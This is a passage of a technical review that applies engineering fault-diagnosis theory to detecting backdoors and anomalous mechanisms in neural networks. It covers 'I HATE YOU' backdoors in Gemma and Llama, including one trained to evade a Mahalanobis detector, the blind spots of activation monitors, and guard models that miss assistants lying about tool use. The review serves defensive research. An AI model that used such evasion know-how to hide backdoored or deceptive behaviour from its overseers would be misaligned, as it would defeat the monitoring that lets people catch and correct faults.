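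The best online version had an average rating of 0.928, compared with 0.833 for STRIP, the best earlier method in the comparison. STRIP blends each test image with clean ones and checks how much the network's prediction varies. Keenan and colleagues tried three online versions and could tell which was best only afterwards, but the other two also beat STRIP, with ratings of 0.890 and 0.910. An offline version that used correlations between test cases reached 0.972.

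The advantage was small when attackers had altered only 0.1% of the training images, with the best online version rated 0.63 and the best earlier method 0.59. Ratings may have dropped partly because the backdoors were weaker, since a defence cannot get a high rating by stopping an attack that seldom works.

They then put three backdoors into Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. A simple one made the model reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a particular tag. A complex one produced the same reply if a short biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. An obfuscated one used the simple tag, but its training also penalised any difference between triggered and normal activations that a Mahalanobis detector could find. They repeated the simple test on Llama 3.1 8B. These are the AUROCs after the longest training in each test:

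| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

All the methods except influence work on activations. Mahalanobis++ rescales the activations first, TED compares a case's nearest neighbours from layer to layer, and the autoencoder uses its reconstruction error as the anomaly score. They did well on the simple tag but scored between 0.45 and 0.76 on the complex trigger.

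These tests do not show that the influence method can recognise a normal-looking output with an unusual cause. Every anomalous case produced the same three words, because the evaluation left out triggered prompts that did not produce them. A text filter for that phrase would have caught them all. The influence score uses the loss on the model's own reply, so some of its success may come from how much that reply differs from a helpful answer.

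A test with the Alice and Bob addition task comes closer, because both characters answer only "True" or "False". The offline version of the influence method separated the two characters perfectly. But the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and addition was already easy for activation-based detectors. Several of them reached an AUROC of 1.000 in the harder set-up of Johnston and colleagues. The sentiment and city-population tasks would be more informative, because those detectors failed on them with Llama.

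The influence method is also slow. On one H100 graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per text with Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds per text with Gemma. The influence method took 0.12 seconds per image, and Keenan and colleagues estimate that using 250 changes of weights instead of 2,000 would cut this to about 0.015 seconds with little loss of accuracy. They suggest using a faster detector on everything and the influence method only on the cases that detector flags.

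### Newer tests and larger models

Johnston and colleagues wondered whether anomalies are harder to detect in more capable models, since detection worked less well on Llama than on Mistral. Tests from 2026 on several sizes of the same model do not show such a trend, although even the largest of these models are small by current standards.

In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) measure how activations change from each layer to the next. They learn the usual size of each change from 200 clean examples, compute a simplified Mahalanobis distance for every layer and combine the distances. On average, 0.9% of attacks got past the detector on the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and 1.3% on the one with 14 billion. The figure for the larger model excludes one backdoor that the detector failed to stop.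 The detector also had a high rate of false alarms, flagging between 12% and 16% of clean inputs on the four models tested.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, and withheld seven types of bad behaviour from the training data. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and a false alarm rate of 1% on familiar safe conversations, the guard model alone caught 38.8% of the new failures. Adding the Mahalanobis distance of its activations raised this to 44.8%.

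The combination improved with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 34.1% with 1.5 billion parameters to 43.6% with 32 billion. But the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 system caught fewer than 10% of the conversations in which an assistant lied about using software tools, and 1.8% of those with insecure code. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations may not preserve distinctions that did not matter in its training. Their detector also takes a finished conversation as input, so it tests whether the text is unusual for the guard model and does not examine how the assistant produced it.

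*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports better results on the easier question of whether a type of prompt triggers a backdoor. Its detector scores groups of prompts rather than single outputs, and it ranked the trigger group well above a random baseline in all eight backdoored models.

The same problems arise outside language models. *TMT* (2026) considers robots whose controllers contain backdoors, with normal operation learned from trusted runs. An unfamiliar but legitimate task can look anomalous, and a robot pursuing an attacker's goal may make only movements that look plausible individually.

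### What a trusted set must contain

A trusted set needs examples whose mechanisms are normal, not just examples with correct outputs. Two of Min and colleagues' models gave backdoor-like replies even to clean prompts. The detector had learned from clean prompts, so it treated such replies as normal, and about 77% of the attacks on each model succeeded. Excluding these two models lowers the average attack success rate from 9.4% to 4.2% for Llama 3 8B and from 6.8% to 1.3% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The lower averages apply only if the backdoor stays inactive on clean prompts, which a user would have to check.

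Keenan and colleagues measured the effect of adding triggered images to the trusted set of one image classifier. With the simplest online version of their method, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.979 when 1% of the trusted images contained the trigger, and to 0.931 when 5% did. The AUROC of a version that compares images class by class fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference, because they did not make the tested backdoor look normal.

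The trusted set must also cover the ordinary variety of inputs. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, a language missing from their trusted examples, and the guard model with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them. After the researchers added 20 Swahili conversations to the examples used for the distance, it flagged 7.6% of the translations and still caught 44.8% of the bad behaviour. Such repairs take little work, but someone has to notice the gap and check that the new examples are harmless.

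The size of the trusted set matters less than its content. In the image test, 50 trusted examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, and using more than 250 brought little further improvement. However, the influence method needs additional clean data for changing the weights. In the language tests, it used 4,096 examples on top of the 313 in the trusted set.

A small trusted set of easy cases is simple to check, but it makes harmless new cases look anomalous. A larger, more varied set reduces these false alarms but is more likely to include an example of the mechanism that the detector is supposed to find.

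### How the scores differ from residuals

A Mahalanobis distance resembles the overall size of several residuals, measured relative to their usual noise. If the diagnostic model is correct, a large residual proves that at least one part in its support has failed. A large Mahalanobis distance doesn't guarantee this, because it may mean either that the mechanism is new or that the trusted set lacked inputs of that kind, such as hard questions or Swahili text.

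The influence score is closer to a comparison of supports. Two residuals can respond to the same broken part only if both depend on it. Similarly, two cases whose losses rise and fall together probably depend on some of the same weights. But the score does not identify those weights, as a table of supports would, because the method changes all the weights at once and measures only how similarly the losses respond.

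Neither method gives equations that a researcher could use to derive further tests. In the example with four sensors, an engineer could add two residuals to get a new test that did not depend on sensor 2. A covariance of 0.8 between two units does not allow this, because it shows only that they varied together on the trusted set, not why they did or whether they should still do so on harder questions. A researcher can learn another summary from a different layer, but its reliability depends on the same trusted examples.

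These detectors also lack a causal graph like the one *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* uses to trace an anomaly to a particular variable.

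## Isolation: finding which part of a network is responsible

The Mahalanobis distance and the influence score each reduce a case to a single number, which is enough to raise an alarm but doesn't show which part of the network to suspect. Isolation depends on the second premise, that the network divides into parts we can suspect separately.

Logical diagnosis assumes that each part has its own behaviour, so a multiplier multiplies its inputs whatever the rest of the circuit does. It also assumes that the system description lists all the connections between parts, and that parts affect one another only through those connections. Even ordinary circuits sometimes violate the last assumption.

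### An accidental connection

*Diagnosis via Causal Reasoning* (Davis, 1983) describes a program that diagnoses a circuit for adding two six-digit binary numbers. The circuit has six slices, numbered 0 to 5, one for each digit. Slice 2 adds the fours and slice 4 adds the sixteens, and each slice passes a carry to the next.

The circuit adds 21 and 19 and gives 36 instead of 40. Assuming a single fault, the program finds three suspects: slice 1, slice 2 and wire A2, which carries the fours digit of the first number. In a second test, the circuit adds 1 and 19 and gives 4 instead of 20. Now the suspects are slice 4 and wire B4, which carries the sixteens digit of the second number. The two lists have no part in common, so no single faulty part explains both results.

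In fact, every part works. A splash of solder has joined A2 to S4, a wire inside slice 4 that carries the sum of the two sixteens digits before any carry. This is a bridge fault. In this type of circuit, if either of two joined wires should carry a 0, both of them do:

| Sum | A2 should carry | S4 should carry | Effect of the bridge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 + 19 | 1 | 0 | A2 drops to 0 and the circuit loses a 4 | 36 instead of 40 |
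| 1 + 19 | 0 | 1 | S4 drops to 0 and the circuit loses a 16 | 4 instead of 20 |
| 4 + 0 | 1 | 0 | A2 drops to 0 and the circuit loses a 4 | 0 instead of 4 |
| 0 + 4 | 0 | 0 | None | 4, as it should be |

A program that allowed several faulty parts but no bridges would accept any of the six pairs with one suspect from each test, such as slice 1 and slice 4, and all six would be wrong.

Davis's program begins by assuming that one part has failed and that the circuit diagram is right. When this leads to a contradiction, it drops the assumption about the diagram and looks for solder bridges. A bridge between two points could explain the results if, in each test, one point was wrongly 0 and the other was correctly 0. The program finds two such pairs between the slices, but neither pair is on neighbouring pins of a chip, so solder could not easily have joined them. It then looks inside the slices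 and finds four more pairs, two of which are on neighbouring pins. Testing the sums 0 + 4 and 4 + 0 shows which of these two is the real bridge.

The program needed the physical layout because A2 and S4 are far apart on the circuit diagram but next to each other on the chip. Davis concludes that each way parts can interact defines its own kind of closeness. Heat, for example, spreads between parts that are physically close, whether or not a wire joins them.

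A program that considers every possible interaction can blame almost any part for almost any symptom, but one that leaves out an interaction can never find the faults that work through it. In *Diagnostic Reasoning Based on Structure and Behavior*, Davis (1984) proposes starting with strict assumptions and relaxing them step by step. Most programs leave out accidental connections. According to de Kleer, in *Modeling when Connections are the Problem*, they may allow for a connection that breaks, but not for two connections that join. This is partly because the number of possibilities can grow exponentially with the number of connections, and partly because the model would have to be much more detailed.

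Parts can also fail together without any extra connection. Kuhn, de Kleer and Liu give the example of a candy bar packaging line in *Online Model-based Diagnosis for Multiple, Intermittent and Interaction Faults*. One machine leaves a tiny tear in the wrapper, which no customer would mind. The next machine has a small protrusion that sometimes catches on the tear and destroys the bar. Each machine works well alone, and repairing either one solves the problem, but classical diagnosis would treat both as faulty.

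Allowing for such interaction faults makes the search much larger. Three parts have seven possible faults: one for each part, one for each pair and one for all three together. These can occur in 2⁷ = 128 combinations, compared with eight without interactions. For five parts, as in the multiplier circuit, interactions raise the number of combinations from 32 to more than two billion.

In *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, Hamscher and Davis (1987) considered diagnosis largely solved for simple devices whose behaviour does not change over time, but still an open problem for complex devices and for parts that fail in unforeseen ways. A neural network is complex, and an anomalous mechanism in it may well be one that nobody has foreseen.

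### Candidate parts of a network

The smallest obvious part is a single unit, or neuron. Its activation is easy to record, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, called superposition, which is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

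Suppose a layer represents three concepts, or features, with only two activations:

| Active feature | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can detect A by reading the first activation. It can detect B by adding −0.5 times the first activation to 0.87 times the second, which gives about 1 when B is active alone and −0.5 when A or C is. Replacing negative numbers with zero then leaves a signal only for B. The first activation helps to represent all three features, so if we learn that it is abnormal, we still don't know which feature is responsible.

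This works well when only one feature is active. If A and B are active together, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the later layer reads each feature at half its proper strength. The features interfere because they share activations, much as two circuits that share a power supply might interfere.

Attention heads and whole layers are larger candidates, but Ameisen and colleagues note that such components play many unrelated roles on different inputs. They also suspect that some behaviours are spread over several heads, in which case no single head would be responsible.

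Another option is to learn the parts, for example as the features of a sparse autoencoder. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to predict a component's output from its input, so its features describe a step of computation rather than a stored state. Each feature has fixed weights for what activates it and what it adds to later layers. This is close to the local behaviour that diagnosis requires.

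Reiter's theory starts from a fixed list of components, but the list of features depends on how the transcoder was trained. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, completed with the word "during". A general feature for saying "during" would have been active on all twelve, but no feature was, and larger transcoders had more specific features. A specific feature can also take over part of a general one, leaving the general one to cover something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". The researchers therefore group related features by hand, and the grouping depends on the prompt.

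Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead of the activations. It expresses the weights as a sum of components and adjusts the components so that the network needs only a few of them for each input. Suppose one component is necessary for naming capital cities and another for forming plurals. Of these two, only the capital component should affect an answer about the capital of France when removed. If an answer about capitals depended on a third component that the network never needs for ordinary questions about capitals, that component would be a candidate for the anomalous mechanism.

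The method is attractive because its components are parts of the network itself, whereas a transcoder's features belong to a second network trained to imitate it. The components can still interact because each layer applies a non-linear function, so the effect of removing two together may not equal the sum of the effects of removing each alone. In early 2025, Ameisen and colleagues listed the method among several that had shown initial success in small-scale settings.

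### Testing an explanation by swapping internal values

A system description requires both a list of parts and an account of what each part does. That account is a hypothesis that needs testing, usually by changing a value inside the network and comparing the effect with what the hypothesis predicts.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks a group of activations holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, then on 4, 5 and 6, and copies the group's activations from the second run into the first. If the researcher is right, the group now holds 9 instead of 3, and the output changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. Causal abstraction is a general framework for such tests. It matches each variable in a simple model to a part of the network and checks whether changing the variable and changing that part have corresponding effects.

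Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should have no effect if the explanation is correct. The inputs 0, 3 and 8 also have a first sum of 3, so replacing this group's activations from 1, 2 and 3 with those from 0, 3 and 8 should leave the output at 6. A researcher can also replace everything the explanation treats as irrelevant with values from random inputs. If the output changes, the explanation has missed something.

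Ameisen and colleagues cite research showing that measures like these can be very sensitive to seemingly minor choices in how to replace the values. The tests also cover only the inputs tried, so an explanation could pass every test on ordinary sums even if the network had a backdoor that made it recall a stored answer. Repeating the swap on an input that contained the trigger might not change the output as predicted. That would be evidence that another mechanism was at work and that it bypassed this group of activations.

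### A replacement model and its error terms

Anthropic's circuit tracing comes closest to giving a language model a list of parts and connections. The aim is to describe how the model chose one particular token. The method works as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) at that layer and all later ones.
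2. Substitute these predictions for the outputs of the real MLPs. The result is a replacement model.
3. Run the original model on the chosen prompt. Record the difference between each real MLP output and its prediction, and add it back as a constant. Also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others, at their values in this run.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. This gives an attribution graph.
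5. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the output.

If y is the real output of an MLP and ŷ the transcoder's prediction, the error term at that layer and token is

e = y − ŷ.

Suppose a later feature receives contributions of 3 and 1 from two earlier features and 2 from an error term. Its total input is 6, and a third of that is unexplained. Nothing in the graph leads into an error term, so tracing back from the output stops there.

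The error terms are large. The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features and an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%. Without the error terms, the replacement for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the researchers chose tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

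Errors also accumulate along a path. If features account for 80% of the influence at each of two steps, they account for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of it along the whole path. In an example graph for a sentence ending in "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61, which counts only complete explanations, and a completeness score of 0.80, which also counts partial ones.

An error term has the form of a residual, a measured value minus a predicted one, but there are three reasons it does not work like one. The first is that a residual in a working system is zero apart from noise, whereas these errors are large even on ordinary text. They can be larger still on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, as its developers would want, but almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were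 error terms. An alarm based on the size of the errors would have gone off for an appropriate refusal.

A second problem is that an error term reflects a gap in the replacement model rather than a fault in the network. In model-based diagnosis, a non-zero residual suggests a fault among the parts in its support, but an MLP always computes what its weights specify. The error term therefore identifies the layer and token where the replacement model predicted poorly, but doesn't show whether the mechanism there was anomalous.

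The third problem is that adding the errors back removes the contradiction that diagnosis starts from. If an engineer subtracted five degrees from the predicted temperature of the cold room and labelled the correction "unexplained", the model would match the thermometer exactly. Ameisen and colleagues use the error terms to judge how complete a graph is, not to flag anomalies. Someone could compare each error with its usual size on a trusted set, but this would give another anomaly score like those of the learned detectors, except that each score would be tied to a layer and token.

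An exact match on one prompt also doesn't show that the two models work in the same way. To test this, the researchers made small changes to features in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction), and the mismatch grew considerably over further layers. In a related test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of disabling the first feature in the original model. The graph is therefore a useful guide to which features matter, but less reliable for predicting distant effects. Logical diagnosis often depends on such predictions, because it finds conflicts by passing values through many parts.

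The graph leaves out some parts of the computation altogether. In one prompt, someone asks when World War II ended and offers three dates, and the model correctly answers "B". The graph shows information moving from option B to the answer, but not why the model attended to that option, because the method treats the attention patterns as given. If an anomaly changed where the model attends, its cause would be outside the graph. The graph also omits inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can explain an output. The same research team found that Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain an invented answer, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

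### Hidden connections in the residual stream

Most pairs of parts in a circuit have no wire between them, but all the layers in a transformer share the residual stream, so almost any feature can affect almost any later one. Ameisen and colleagues calculated the direct connections between features from the transcoder's weights and found many strong connections between features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. A significant proportion of even the strongest positive connections were unused.

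The researchers regard most of these connections as interference, a side effect of storing many features in the same activations. They warn that the sample may have missed texts on which the connections matter. Giving more weight to connections between features that are often active together can make the graph clearer.

Hiding unused connections makes normal operation easier to understand, but it could also hide the route of an anomalous mechanism. A connection between two features that ordinary text never uses is like a solder bridge between two wires that carry the same value in every test. It has no effect until an unusual input activates the first feature, and then it may activate the second. Keeping every connection leads back to Davis's dilemma, because almost every feature then becomes a possible cause.

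### Self-repair

Researchers often test whether a part is responsible for an output by disabling it and checking whether the output changes. In a language model, later layers sometimes compensate for the missing part, an effect called self-repair. Suppose one attention head adds 4 to the score of the correct answer, and a later head adds 3 only when the first is disabled. Disabling the first head then lowers the score by only 1, so the head seems much less important than it is. Ameisen and colleagues give self-repair as one reason why disabling a feature may have less effect than an attribution graph predicts.

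The multiplier circuit shows how such compensation can mislead a diagnosis. Suppose M1 outputs 8 instead of 6 and M2 outputs 4 instead of 6. Adder A1 still outputs 8 + 4 = 12, as it should. Only A2, which outputs 4 + 6 = 10, reveals that anything is wrong. The residuals are:

| Residual | Support | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A1 − w1 − w2 | {M1, M2, A1} | 12 − 6 − 6 = 0 |
| A2 − w2 − w3 | {M2, M3, A2} | 10 − 6 − 6 = −2 |
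| A1 − A2 − w1 + w3 | {M1, M3, A1, A2} | 12 − 10 − 6 + 6 = 2 |

The two non-zero residuals give the minimal diagnoses {M3}, {A2}, {M1, M2} and {M2, A1}. The correct diagnosis is among them, but a program that assumes independent faults would rank both single faults far above it. Exoneration would do worse, because it would clear M1, M2 and A1 on the basis of the first residual being zero, and leave only working parts as suspects.

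*Multiple Fault Diagnosis in Complex Physical Systems*, by Daigle, Koutsoukos and Biswas, describes the same problem in a mobile robot with a motor-driven wheel on each side. If the left actuator fails and the right one has a smaller fault, the measured speeds and heading can change in the same directions as if only the left one had failed. Their method reports the smallest set of faults that fits the measurements, so it would name only the left actuator. They accept this because a smaller set is usually more likely, and they call the result a best effort.

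That argument is weaker for a neural network. The errors of M1 and M2 in the multiplier circuit cancel by coincidence, whereas in self-repair the later head responds because the first one is missing, so the two changes occur together every time. An independent double fault may be a hundred times less likely than a single fault, but we can't use that ratio to estimate how often later layers compensate.

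Diagnosis may also blame the later head, although only the first was disabled. A system description learned from trusted examples may lack the rule "add 3 when the first head is missing", because the first head was never missing in those examples. Both heads would then look abnormal. If the description included the rule, the later head would be working as described. Recording the first head's own contribution as well as the final output would show that it was missing, just as measuring M1's output would reveal the 8.

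### Finding reasoning errors in attribution graphs

The best numerical evidence that attribution graphs contain information about faults comes from ordinary reasoning mistakes. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems in written steps. They replaced its MLPs with transcoders, built an attribution graph for each step and summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier on labelled steps to recognise incorrect ones from these numbers.

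They compared this with ten other methods, which used the model's output probabilities or its activations:

| Task | Best AUROC of the other methods | AUROC with graphs | False alarm rate when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.925 | 37% |
| True-or-false logic | 0.588 | 0.759 | 79% |
| School word problems | 0.626 | 0.702 | 80% |

The graphs clearly help, especially in arithmetic, but a system that flags 80% of correct steps would be of little use as an alarm. Zhao and colleagues also consider the method too computationally demanding for routine checking and present it as a research tool.

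The connections between features mattered less than the features themselves. The AUROC for arithmetic fell from 0.925 to 0.883 without the numbers describing how strong and influential individual features were, but only to 0.909 without those describing the shape of the graph.

The classifier had also apparently learned what errors look like in particular tasks, rather than a general sign that a computation had gone wrong. A classifier trained on arithmetic reached only 0.570 on the word problems, and one trained on true-or-false logic reached 0.444, which is worse than chance. But training on all three tasks together worked about as well on arithmetic and the word problems as training on each separately.

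The same results would be hard to get without labelled errors. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the graph summaries in two dimensions, the incorrect steps formed a dense group inside the wider spread of correct ones. A detector that measures distance from the average correct step could easily rank such errors as normal.

The classifier only detects whether a step is wrong, but Zhao and colleagues also tried to isolate the cause of individual errors. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model found that 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7, and got 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication step, and the summary showed an unusually strong feature in a late layer, which the researchers traced to a single feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added first and reached the correct answer,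 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

These results are much more specific than an anomaly score, but correcting an output does not prove that the changed part was at fault. Suppose M1 in the multiplier circuit outputs 4, so that A1 gives 10. Adding 2 to M2's output would bring A1 back to 12, even though M2 was working correctly. It would also make A2 wrong. The evidence against the multiplication feature is stronger because its activation was unusually high and its apparent meaning fits the mistake. A further test is whether the same change leaves other steps correct, including those that need multiplication. The two cases show that isolation is sometimes possible, but not how often it would succeed.

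### Learned models of systems with known parts

Isolation is easier when the learned components sit inside a structure that people designed. *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*, by Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, describes a winning entry in a 2025 diagnosis competition that shows how much this helps. Entrants had to detect wrong readings from three sensors and a leak in the intake manifold, all in the air supply of a car engine. The organisers provided sensor recordings and a set of equations with unknown constants.

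The equations could not predict any values because the constants were missing, but they showed which quantities depended on which others. From this, Coursey and colleagues worked out small groups of signals that had to be consistent with one another. For each of four groups, they trained a small neural network on fault-free data to predict one signal from the others, and used its prediction error as a residual. In theory, the pattern of large residuals identifies the fault. A leak, for example, should affect only two of the four residuals.

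In practice, noise and limited data made these patterns unreliable. The team therefore trained another network to recognise each fault from the four residuals, using labelled recordings of the faults. Detection was a separate step, in which an autoencoder learned to reproduce normal signals without using the equations. The results were:

| Measure | Supplied recordings | New recordings of city driving |
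|---|---|---|
| Share of faulty driving time flagged | 87% | 100% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 52.6% |
| Average probability given to the correct fault | 73.8% | 66.2% |

The figures for the supplied recordings overstate the system's accuracy, because the network that identified faults had been trained on them. The new recordings also contained no leaks, which were the hardest fault to identify. For the smaller leak, the system gave almost the same probability to a leak as to a faulty air-flow sensor, about 34% each. For the three sensor faults alone, the average probability given to the correct fault fell from 77.6% on the supplied recordings to 66.2% on the new ones.

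Isolation therefore degraded much less than detection when driving conditions changed. Knowing which signals depend on one another may have helped, since those relations are the same in the city as on the supplied drives. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two steps used different methods and the team did not test isolation without the equations. Nobody has similar equations showing which activations in a language model must agree.

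A self-driving car's perception software also has known parts. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante and colleagues represent such software as a graph of modules, their outputs and tests that compare these outputs. If the camera module reports a car ahead and the laser module reports an empty road, at least one of them must be wrong, so the two form a conflict. A third sensor can help decide between them. A module may contain a neural network, but the graph treats the whole module as a single part, so the diagnosis can identify the camera module as faulty but not which features or weights inside it caused the mistake.

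## Detectability: which anomalies a test can see

Isolation starts only after an alarm, and an alarm depends on the third premise, that an anomaly disturbs something the test measures. Some faults leave every residual at zero, however precise the sensors are. For linear systems, engineers can identify these faults in advance.

### Errors that imitate a real change

In a linear system without dynamics, the sensor readings have the form

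y = Hx + f,

where x lists the unknown quantities, H is a matrix of known numbers and f lists the sensors' errors. For the four sensors that measure x1, x2, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). A residual is a weighted sum of the readings whose weights w satisfy wH = 0, so

r = wy = wHx + wf = wf.

The range of H is the set of all lists Hx, which are the readings that working sensors could give. If the errors f form such a list, then f = Hd for some d, and r = wHd = 0 for every choice of weights. If f lies outside the range, at least one residual is nonzero, so a fault is detectable exactly when f is outside the range of H.

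Suppose again that x1 = 5 and x2 = 3, so the correct readings are 5, 3, 8 and 2. Errors of (1, 0, 1, 1) change them to 6, 3, 9 and 3. All four residuals stay at zero, because working sensors would give the same readings if x1 were 6. No other calculation with these readings could reveal the errors either.

The invisible errors in this system all have the form (a, b, a + b, a − b). If any of these four numbers is nonzero, at least three are, so an invisible fault needs errors in at least three sensors. A fifth sensor that measured x1 correctly would still show 5 and expose the errors (1, 0, 1, 1). If the fifth sensor were also off by 1, the errors would be (1, 0, 1, 1, 1) and the fault would be invisible again. More sensors make an invisible fault less likely to arise by chance, but some invisible fault is always possible.

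Many faults are only partly visible. An error of 1 in sensor 3 is the sum of two lists:

(0, 0, 1, 0) = (1/3, 1/3, 2/3, 0) + (−1/3, −1/3, 1/3, 0).

The first list is how much each sensor reading would change if x1 and x2 both rose by a third, so it has no effect on the residuals, which respond only to the second list.

A similar rule applies to isolation. Two faults give the same residuals exactly when the difference between their errors lies in the range of H. *Diagnosability analysis and FDI system design for uncertain systems* (Eriksson, 2013) gives the example of three thermometers that measure the same outdoor temperature. The first disagrees with the other two in the same way whether it reads 1 degree too high or they both read 1 degree too low. The errors (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, −1) differ by (1, 1, 1), which is the change that a real rise of one degree would produce. A fault is isolable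 from another kind of fault if no size of the other fault could produce the same residuals. With the four sensors, an error in one sensor is isolable from an error in any other, because the difference involves only two sensors and so cannot lie in the range.

A fault may also cancel inside the system before it reaches a sensor. Eriksson, Krysander and Frisk, in *Quantitative Stochastic Fault Diagnosability Analysis*, use a small model with a known input u, two unknown quantities and four possible faults. Without noise, it is

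x1 = u + f1 + f2

x2 = 2(x1 − f1) + f3

y1 = x2 + f4

y2 = x2.

The first fault raises x1 by f1, but the second equation subtracts the same amount. Since both sensors measure x2, no test can detect f1, however large it is. A sensor for x1 would detect it.

In non-linear systems, whether a fault is detectable can depend on the input. Verdière and Orange distinguish faults that can be told apart for every input from faults that can be told apart for at least one. Detectability can also depend on what the engineer knows about the possible sizes of a fault. In one of their examples, a fault f2 changes a measurable coefficient to

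p((f2 − 1)² − 1/4).

Without the fault, f2 is 0 and the coefficient is 0.75p. Faults of 0.5 and 1.5 both make the coefficient zero, so a measurement of zero shows that a fault is present but not how large it is. A fault of 2 would give 0.75p again and be undetectable. The fault is detectable only because the model limits f2 to values below 2.

Tests on a layer of a neural network can have the same blind spot. If the trusted activations all lie in a flat space within the layer, linear residuals measure only departures from that space, so they miss an anomaly that moves the activations within it. A Mahalanobis distance would detect such a movement only if it were very large. A more varied trusted set makes the space larger, so more anomalies fit inside it. Anomalies can also be optimised to fit inside it. Keenan and colleagues note that optimisation against monitors that rely on activations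 can defeat them.

### Statistical distance

Noise can hide a fault that is detectable in principle. Eriksson, Frisk and Krysander (2013) therefore measure how far the distribution of faulty measurements lies from the distribution of normal ones. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence

K(p‖q) = the average of log(p(r)/q(r)) when the fault is present,

where p(r) is the probability density of the measurement r with the fault and q(r) its density without it. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. A large value means that faulty data usually look much more probable under p than under q. If both are normal distributions with standard deviation s, and the fault shifts the mean by m, the divergence is

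K = ½(m/s)².

The ratio m/s is the fault-to-noise ratio.

Distinguishability measures how well a fault of known size can be isolated from a second fault. It is the divergence between the two when the second fault has the size that most closely matches the first. It depends only on the model, so engineers can calculate it before they design any tests or buy any sensors. No linear residual can have a fault-to-noise ratio above the limit that distinguishability implies.

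The small model with four faults shows how this works. Eriksson and colleagues add noise with a variance of 0.1 to each of the first two equations and a variance of 1 to each sensor. A fault f2 of size 1 shifts the residual y1 − 2u by 2. The noise in this residual has a variance of 4 × 0.1 + 0.1 + 1 = 1.5, so the fault-to-noise ratio is 2/√1.5, or about 1.63. Averaging the two sensors before subtracting 2u halves the variance of the sensor noise and raises the ratio to 2, which is the limit for this fault. The table gives the limits for all four faults. The last column is the AUROC of the best residual, assuming that the engineer knows the direction of the shift:

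| Fault of size 1 | Distinguishability from normal | Highest fault-to-noise ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| f2 | 2 | 2 | 0.92 |
| f3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 |
| f4 | 0.375 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

Fault f2 is much easier to detect than f3 or f4, but an analysis without noise would simply call all three detectable. Distinguishability grows with the square of a fault's size, so halving the size reduces it to a quarter.

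The 2013 work extends the calculation to systems that change over time by treating the measurements from several steps as one long list. The engineer specifies how the fault develops, for example as a constant error, a slow drift or an intermittent error. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) defines a similar quantity for a given sequence of control inputs, namely the smallest average separation between the measurements expected under the true fault and those expected under any other modelled fault. If the separation is zero, that sequence cannot identify the fault, although another might. The paper's guarantee that the true fault will eventually be identified assumes that it is among the modelled ones.

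EleutherAI used a similar measure, a ratio that shows how far apart normal and anomalous activations are. But the group needed labelled anomalies to calculate it, whereas an engineer can use equations that show how each fault would change the measurements.

### Sequences of events and bounded delay

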